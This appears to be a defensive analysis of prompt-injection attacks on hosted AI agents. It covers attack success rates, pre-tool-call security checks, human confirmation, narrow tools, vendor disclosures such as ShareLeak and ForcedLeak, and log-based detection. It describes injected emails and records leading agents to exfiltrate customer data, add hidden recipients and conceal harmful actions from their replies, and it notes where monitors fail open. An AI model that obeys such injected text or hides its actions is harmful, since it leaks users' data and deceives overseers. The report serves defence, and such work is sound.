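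OpenAI found low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A company that tests its email agent only by chatting with it could therefore underestimate the risk.

Anthropic's results for browser agents depend heavily on additional safeguards. In May, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged. Two months later, the success rate against Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Anthropic writes in the September system card that browser attacks its testers developed against Opus 4.7 still work on newer models when those safeguards are off. A company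 using the same model through another platform may not get the same protection.

These attack rates don't measure how useful the agents were, because the competition's judges scored the harmful action and its concealment, not whether the agent finished the user's task. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure both attack success and task completion, so they are a better guide to how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness, although many of their published results are for older models.

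### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is still about 63 per cent.

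Real attempts are not independent, and in published tests attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions with results from Anthropic, Schneier, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the coding tests, the last column gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured result |
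|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 coding, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |

The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of a company's agents never follow an injection and the other half follow 2 per cent of them. The average is 1 per cent, but an attacker who sends 500 emails to one randomly chosen agent has about a 50 per cent chance of success, not the 99 per cent they would have if every agent followed 1 per cent of injections. Similar wordings also tend to fail for the same reason, so resending almost the same email does little to improve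 the attacker's chances.

Attackers learn from failed attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and block them. But an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim can send one email to each of a thousand companies, so that each sees only one attempt.

In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. But those attempts were spread over many people and scenarios, so the trend might not hold for a single agent. A company can learn more about its risk by having testers make several hundred varied attempts on its own agent than by reading a model's single-attempt score. Tests of this kind are becoming more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest that offers prizes for injections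 against production agent harnesses, which include the software around the model.

### Defender's check before each tool call

Copilot Studio can send each tool call to an outside security service for approval before the tool runs. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or a program the customer has written. If Defender blocks a call, the user sees a notice and the security team gets an alert, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*.

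The service receives much more information than an ordinary permission check does. According to Microsoft, the request contains the user's message, recent chat history, the results of earlier tool calls, and the identities of the agent and the user. It also includes the tool the agent plans to call, the values for that call, and the model's explanation for choosing the tool.

In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the agent uses the right address but adds an outsider as a blind-copy recipient. The mail system would accept the request because the agent is allowed to send email. The security service can compare the recipients with the user's request, and it blocks the call because of the blind-copy address.

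In Microsoft's invoice-mailbox scenario, Defender blocks the agent's search of company documents, while in the shared-document scenario it intervenes only when the agent tries to email the file. Blocking the search is safer because the agent then has no stolen data to reveal in another way. But Microsoft devised these scenarios to illustrate its own product, and it gives no figures for how many attacks Defender catches or how many legitimate calls it blocks.

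The check has a one-second time limit. If the service responds late or returns an error, Copilot Studio runs the tool by default, so an outage at the security provider can remove the protection while the agent keeps working. An administrator can choose "Block the query" instead, but then an outage stops the agent from using its tools. Microsoft's instructions for developers state that a late response counts as approval, without mentioning this setting. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a competing security service, says the administrator's setting applies. A customer can check whether the setting applies to late responses by connecting a test service that responds too slowly.

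Other gaps arise because Copilot Studio calls the service before a tool runs, not afterwards, and CrowdStrike's product does not scan the tool's output. The service must allow or block the whole call, so it cannot remove a card number and let the rest through. Microsoft includes earlier results in the next request, so a provider can examine them then, but an agent that answers in the chat may not call another tool. In Tenable's test, the travel agent looked up three bookings and put them in its reply, so the service would have had to recognise the lookups themselves as suspicious.

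A provider should also be cautious about the model's explanation. Hostile text that has misled the model may also have influenced the explanation, which could make a theft look like routine work. The recipient's address and the record number are more reliable because they determine what the tool will do.

The check doesn't run on classic Copilot Studio agents, which don't use a model to plan their steps. For other agents, administrators for both Defender and Power Platform, the Microsoft service that hosts the agents, must set it up. The Defender version is part of Defender for Cloud Apps (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), which needs its own licence. A company also has to send conversations and tool results to the security provider, which may store them in another region.

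A Microsoft notice on itelio set the feature's general release for 10 December 2025, although Microsoft's set-up instructions have also labelled it a preview.

### Human confirmation

A person who reviews an action before it happens can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed. AppOmni recommends this review, which ServiceNow calls supervised mode, for ServiceNow tools that can change records or send email. Administrators should also check that a separate system property, which is off by default, has not been turned on. When it is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools without supervision.

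Salesforce reportedly now requires an employee to confirm agents' emails by default. This might stop an attack like PipeLeak, depending on what the confirmation request shows. The employee would learn very little from "Send follow-up email?", but might notice an unknown address and other customers' records if the request showed the full recipient list and message.

None of the tests of hosted agents measured how often employees notice an injected action, but the competition gives some reason to doubt that they reliably would. Participants repeatedly got agents to hide a harmful action from the final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that logs of tool calls are too long and complex for people to inspect well. The request for approval should therefore be short, and software should build it from the actual tool call, not from the model's summary.

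Confirmation also has to come from the right person. In a public chat, the user may be the attacker, and Tenable's tester would have confirmed a trip for $0. Zenity's customer-service agent ran with nobody present, so requiring confirmation would have meant having an employee review its emails later and making customers wait.

If an agent sends 2,000 emails a day and staff take 30 seconds to review each one, the reviews take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless emails may also stop reading them carefully. Confirmation is more practical for rare actions with serious consequences, such as a large refund or a change to a customer's email address.

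### Limits on triggers and connectors

A restricted trigger checks who is starting the agent, usually by email address or sign-in, and ignores the message's content. It therefore blocks every stranger's email, even if no classifier would recognise the wording, but it suits only agents that serve a known group. It cannot stop an attacker who has taken over a listed sender's account, and it would not have stopped PipeLeak.

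Copilot Studio shows a warning when makers choose "No authentication", which lets anyone with the link use the agent. Microsoft says administrators can block that option for an environment or the whole company. A public support agent may have to answer people who have not signed in, but those people do not need access to order records.

An administrator can use a data policy to ban a connector from an environment, or a narrower control to switch off single actions, so that an agent could read a mailbox but not send from it. No agent in the environment can then send data out through the blocked connector or action, whatever text the agent has read.

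A policy that lets an agent send email also lets it email an attacker. A general tool for web requests can also undermine the policy, because an agent can use it to reach services directly and bypass the controls built into ready-made connectors. Microsoft recommends keeping such tools in development environments and restricting them where the finished agents run. The main drawback is that a ban also affects legitimate agents in the same environment. A company can reduce this problem by giving its public agents a separate environment.

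### Narrow tools with fixed recipients

A narrow tool leaves the model fewer choices. For example, if the email tool in Zenity's customer-service agent had only been able to email the company's consultants, the agent could not have sent the records to Zenity.

The protection from a fixed recipient address does not depend on recognising an attack, because the model never supplies the address. It fails if the maker overlooks another field that the model can fill in, such as copy or blind copy. It also fails if an attacker can change the stored address or read the approved mailbox.

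The platform's own limits do not provide this protection automatically. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that a Copilot Studio agent cannot add tools or change its own logic unless somebody republishes it. Injected text therefore cannot give an agent a new way to send data out. But Zenity's attack and ShareLeak both used tools the agents already had, so makers also need to restrict the values those tools accept.

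Narrow tools take more work to build than ready-made ones. The company may need separate tools for looking up an order, changing a delivery date and requesting a refund, where one general database tool would do all three. Each new task may need another tool, and the agent won't be able to handle some unusual requests. This tradeoff is usually reasonable for a public agent, because most customers ask for the same few things.

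### A ranking for a public support agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent that answers questions on its website, looks up orders and arranges refunds. The safeguards below are in order of priority, and those that still work after an injection succeeds are near the top.

1. **Let software choose whose records the agent can open.** The order tool should take the customer's identity from a verified sign-in, and visitors who have not signed in should get only public information. The agent's own account should have no wider access, which on Google means replacing the default service agent. An attacker in the chat can then reach only their own orders.
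2. **Fix where information can go.** The agent should answer in the chat or write to the address already on the customer's account, with no copies to anyone else. The shop should also block images and links to unapproved addresses. This protects a customer whose agent reads a hostile review or forum post during the conversation.
3. **Put limits on changes outside the model.** The refund tool should check the order, the amount paid and the shop's rules. An employee should approve large refunds and changes to contact details.
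4. **Remove connectors the agent does not need.** A separate environment with a strict data policy keeps a later mistake by the maker from adding an open email tool or unrestricted web requests.
5. **Choose a resistant model and keep the classifier on.** Both can stop many attacks at little extra effort. The shop should then have testers attack the complete agent repeatedly, through every source of text it reads.
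6. **Add a check before each tool call, and set it to block on errors.** It may catch misuse that the fixed limits allow, but Microsoft has published no detection rates, and the check brings extra cost and shares customers' data with another service.

The order would change for an agent that must compare many customers' records or write to people the shop does not yet know. Fixed limits on records and recipients would prevent much of that work, so checks before each tool call and an employee's approval of outgoing messages would matter more. If the shop cannot carry out those reviews, it can have the agent draft the emails and leave the sending to staff.

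## How do providers handle these flaws, and can customers detect an attack?

Customers can limit an agent's tools and permissions, but only the provider can fix the platform itself. In response to the findings described so far, Microsoft issued patches and paid a bounty, ServiceNow said its platform was behaving as intended, and Amazon fixed a problem it had earlier decided to leave alone.

### The disclosures compared

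The table gives the number of days between report and repair only where both dates are published. The repair date for ForcedLeak comes from Nudge Security.

| Finding | Reported to provider | Provider's classification | Severity score | Response | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Agent (Google) | November 2025 | No public rating | None | First fix in April 2026, full fix in June | Exact dates not public |
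| Zenity's Copilot Studio attack (Microsoft) | 21 February 2025 | Critical, information disclosure | None public | Fix on 24 April 2025 | 62 |
| ShareLeak (Microsoft) | Not public | Critical, information disclosure | 7.5 | Patch on 15 January 2026 | Report date not public |
| PipeLeak (Salesforce) | Not public | "Configuration-specific" | None | Repair of the specific scenario, according to Claw Times | Dates not public |
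| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | 28 July 2025 | Prompt injection risk | 9.4, from Noma | Trusted URLs and recovery of the domain on 8 September 2025 | 42 |
| AgentCore domain-name lookups (Amazon) | 1 September 2025 | "Operating as expected" | 8.1, later 7.5 | Fix, withdrawal, new documentation, then repair on 15 April 2026 | 226 |
| Default service agent (Google) | Not public | None public | None | Clearer documentation | No repair announced |
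| Starter toolkit roles (Amazon) | 17 November 2025 | For development and testing only | None | Warning in the documentation | No repair announced |
| Agent discovery (ServiceNow) | Not public | Intended behaviour | None | Clearer documentation | No repair announced |

Microsoft patched ShareLeak 41 days after confirming the flaw. The full fix for Rogue Agent took about seven months, according to The Hacker News.

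The three intervals in days are for different kinds of repair. After 62 days, Microsoft had blocked the wording that Zenity used, probably with a classifier. After 42 days, Salesforce had stopped its agents from showing unapproved web addresses. In a notice quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described this as protection "after a successful prompt injection", so it did not claim to have stopped the injection itself. Amazon took much longer, but its repair closed the lookup route regardless of what text or code an attacker used.

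The severity scores are also hard to compare. ShareLeak and the AgentCore lookups both ended up at 7.5. Microsoft called ShareLeak critical, gave it a public CVE number and paid Zenity $8,000. AWS gave the AgentCore lookups their 7.5 a week after deciding not to fix the problem, and gave BeyondTrust a $100 gift card for Amazon's merchandise shop (BeyondTrust, 2026). Noma's score for ForcedLeak rose from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. None of these scores reflects how much data a particular customer had connected to its agents.

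Rogue Agent has no CVE number, and PipeLeak had none when Capsule published it, possibly because customers had nothing to install. However, Google did obtain a number for the sign-in bypass in Dialogflow's chat window, which also required no action from users, according to NIST's record. A CVE number is still useful in such cases because it gives administrators a permanent public entry to search for, whereas without one they may have to rely on news stories to learn of the flaw.

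MITRE's record lists ShareLeak under command injection, a category for software that fails to neutralise special elements in a command. This category fits ShareLeak's fake system message fairly well, but it makes prompt injection in general sound easier to fix than it is.

### The dispute over intended behaviour

Providers argue that customers decide what their agents may do. A provider cannot tell whether a particular agent needs every customer record or only one. If the provider has documented the default permissions and the customer can change them, the provider regards the agent's permissions as the customer's choice.

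Microsoft supports this view with ten misconfigurations that its security staff see in real companies. In its example, a support employee builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database and turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to have the link. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten misconfigurations in this agent, although nothing in the platform is broken and the employee would have seen a warning.

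The same example also weakens the providers' case. Microsoft writes that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates such an agent. The customer who accepted the risk may therefore be one employee, and the people responsible for the company's data may not know the agent exists.

Researchers object that many customers never chose the dangerous setting. Unit 42 argues that documenting a behaviour does not make its security consequences obvious, and that parts can be unsafe together even when each works as designed. BeyondTrust found an example in AgentCore, where the code interpreter, the runtime and the gateway can all use the same roles. A gateway may need to read stored passwords, and AWS lets a customer attach the gateway's role to an interpreter, which then has access to passwords it does not need.

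Another problem with the argument from documentation is that AWS, Google and ServiceNow explained these defaults more clearly only after Unit 42 or AppOmni had reported them. Customers who deployed agents before then could not have read those explanations first.

Amazon's response to the lookup problem shows that it can be unclear whether a behavior is a flaw or a feature. AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first report within three days, then asked for proof that an attacker could send commands as well as receive data. BeyondTrust supplied it on 20 October 2025. AWS acknowledged the impact two days later and deployed a fix on 1 November.

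By 17 November, AWS had withdrawn that fix and said it was working on "a more robust solution", but on 23 December it chose to change the documentation instead. When the research became public in March, AWS still called Sandbox mode "ideal for production workloads that rely on S3 data".

AWS allowed some lookups because the interpreter needed them to find S3, and the withdrawal of its first fix suggests that the fix caused other problems. But AWS had advertised Sandbox mode as completely isolated, so customers could not have learned of the exception from that description. AWS also recommended the mode for production when it knew that data could leave the sandbox.

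The repair came 30 days after BeyondTrust's publication and at least 149 days after AWS withdrew the first fix. Gebala later found that Sandbox mode could still reach S3 with outside lookups blocked. S3 access therefore did not require those lookups, although AWS may have needed time to find a reliable way to block them. BeyondTrust reports that the repair followed its publication, but the timing alone does not prove that publicity caused it.

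The researchers have the stronger case here because the product lacked a protection AWS had promised. They also have a good case against defaults that customers didn't choose, such as the toolkit's roles and ServiceNow's agent discovery, though customers could change them. The providers' case is strongest when a maker sees a clear warning and dismisses it.

### What a Dialogflow customer can check

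Google records edits to every Dialogflow agent. According to Google Cloud's *Change history*, each entry shows what changed, when and by whom, and administrators can compare the versions before and after the edit. In the insurer example, the opening-hours bot's history should contain the edits that added and removed the hostile Code Block, neither of which would appear in the bot's current settings. Neither Varonis nor The Hacker News includes this history in its recommended checks, but it may be the best place to start.

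Varonis instead recommends searching the audit log for playbook updates by people who rarely make them, from unusual network addresses, or at unusual times. Such a search may miss an attacker who uses the contractor's stolen account during working hours. Varonis adds that the log does not record the exact changes, so an investigator would need the change history to see the code.

The audit log may also be empty, because playbook updates are recorded in Data Access logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that these logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery because they can grow large. An administrator can turn them on for Dialogflow by selecting Dialogflow's interface in the audit settings and enabling data writes, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions*, but this does not recover earlier events. Investigators need a special role to read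 the entries because the ordinary Logs Viewer role does not show them.

Google keeps these entries for 30 days by default, but customers can choose a longer period. Varonis published its findings on 7 July 2026, so a company that began looking that day with the default setting would have found nothing from before early June. The log would no longer have covered most of the months in which the flaw was open.

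Error messages from failed requests can provide another clue, because they may contain output from a Code Block that crashed or deliberately raised an error. Varonis used such an error to display the token it took from the metadata service, so a similar attempt might have left a record. Searching these messages would not reveal a hostile block that ran without errors.

A company may also have recorded the conversations themselves. Google Cloud lets customers log an agent's requests and responses, but this is optional for each agent. If the insurer had turned it on, its staff could search for replies that asked customers to enter a password. They could not detect silent copying this way, because the conversation would look the same. The insurer would also have another collection of sensitive conversations to protect.

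None of these records covers the altered runner, because Google's logs did not record the change and customers could not inspect the container. Google told Axios that customers did not need to act, while Varonis says that it and Google both recommend auditing playbook updates. Both statements can be true if Google meant that customers did not have to install a fix, but a company that read only Google's statement might not have checked its past records.

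### Logs on the other platforms

On Google's Agent Platform, where Unit 42 took the service agent's token, some of the most useful records are also off by default. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists reading sessions, retrieving memories and running code in a sandbox under the Data Access category. Creating or updating a memory falls under a different category, which Google always records. With the default settings, a customer could therefore find a record of an attacker adding a false memory, but not of an attacker stealing every conversation. The default logs also omit reads of files in storage buckets.

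Google's list of logged operations has no entry for publishing a new version of an agent, the step that began XM Cyber's attack. A customer can publish a harmless update to a test agent and check whether any record appears.

A stolen token complicates the search further. Google logs the identity used for each request, so a thief with the service agent's token would appear as the service agent, whose normal activity may look similar. The network address can help to tell them apart, because Google records a public address for requests from the internet but "private" for calls between its own services.

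Amazon makes a similar distinction in CloudTrail, its log of calls to AWS services. CloudTrail records the creation of an agent or code interpreter by default. It records requests to an agent, code runs in an interpreter and file reads in S3 only if customers turn on and pay for logging of these "data events". With the default settings, CloudTrail would not have recorded BeyondTrust reading the three files in its test. Customers also had little chance of seeing the lookups that carried the data out, because Sandbox mode ran outside their networks. In its reply to BeyondTrust, AWS presented network visibility as an advantage of VPC mode.

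Copilot Studio normally saves conversation transcripts for 30 days, so customers can better see what an agent told its users. A company could, for example, find a chat in which an agent gave one person several customers' bookings. Alerts about blocked tool calls require the optional check by Defender or another outside service.

Microsoft also publishes ready-made Defender searches for risky agents. They find agents that let the model choose an email's recipient, agents that use maker credentials, and published agents that nobody has used for 30 days. One of these searches should have flagged Zenity's customer-service agent before anyone attacked it. But the searches only check how agents are configured, so they cannot show whether an attacker has already used one.

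Attacks through content can leave evidence that attacks through code do not, such as the planted leads in ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. Nudge Security recommends searching leads for image code, odd phrasing and text that reads like instructions. A match shows that somebody tried an injection, but the agent may not have followed it. To find out whether data left the company, it would also need to check sent email in the case of PipeLeak, or records of employees' web requests in the case of ForcedLeak.

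### Evidence of real attacks

As of early December 2026, no published account of the nine findings in the table identifies a real victim. The companies involved know of no malicious use of Rogue Agent or ShareLeak, and STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists the attack code for ShareLeak as unproven. The researchers carried out the other attacks on their own test agents and accounts.

Headlines can make a researcher's experiment look like a real attack. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an incident entry dated 31 March, describes "unauthorized access to sensitive customer data". That access was part of Unit 42's own experiment, and Unit 42 reports no data theft from a real company.

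In August 2025, however, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chat assistant made by Salesloft, to copy records from many companies' Salesforce systems. Salesforce disabled Drift's connection and later those of Salesloft's other apps. It said the incident did not come from a vulnerability in its core platform.

The thieves used the tokens to request the records directly, so they did not have to mislead a model. The theft shows that criminals value the lasting access companies give to chat software. It is not evidence that criminals used ForcedLeak or PipeLeak, because it did not involve prompt injection or an Agentforce agent.

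"No known exploitation" is weak evidence of safety unless an attack would probably have left a trace and somebody looked for it. Let p be the chance of an attack before a search, and d the chance that the search would detect one. If the search finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance of an attack is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a company estimates a 2 per cent chance that somebody attacked its chatbot, then searches its logs and finds nothing. If the search would detect 90 per cent of attacks, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. If most logging was off and the search would detect only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 1.8 per cent.

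For Rogue Agent, many customers were probably closer to the second case. Google could investigate more easily because it ran the containers. It says it has "no known indication of customer compromise", but it has not published what records it searched or how far back they went, so customers cannot judge how likely it would have been to find an attack. Customers can turn on better logs now, but those won't cover what happened before the repair.
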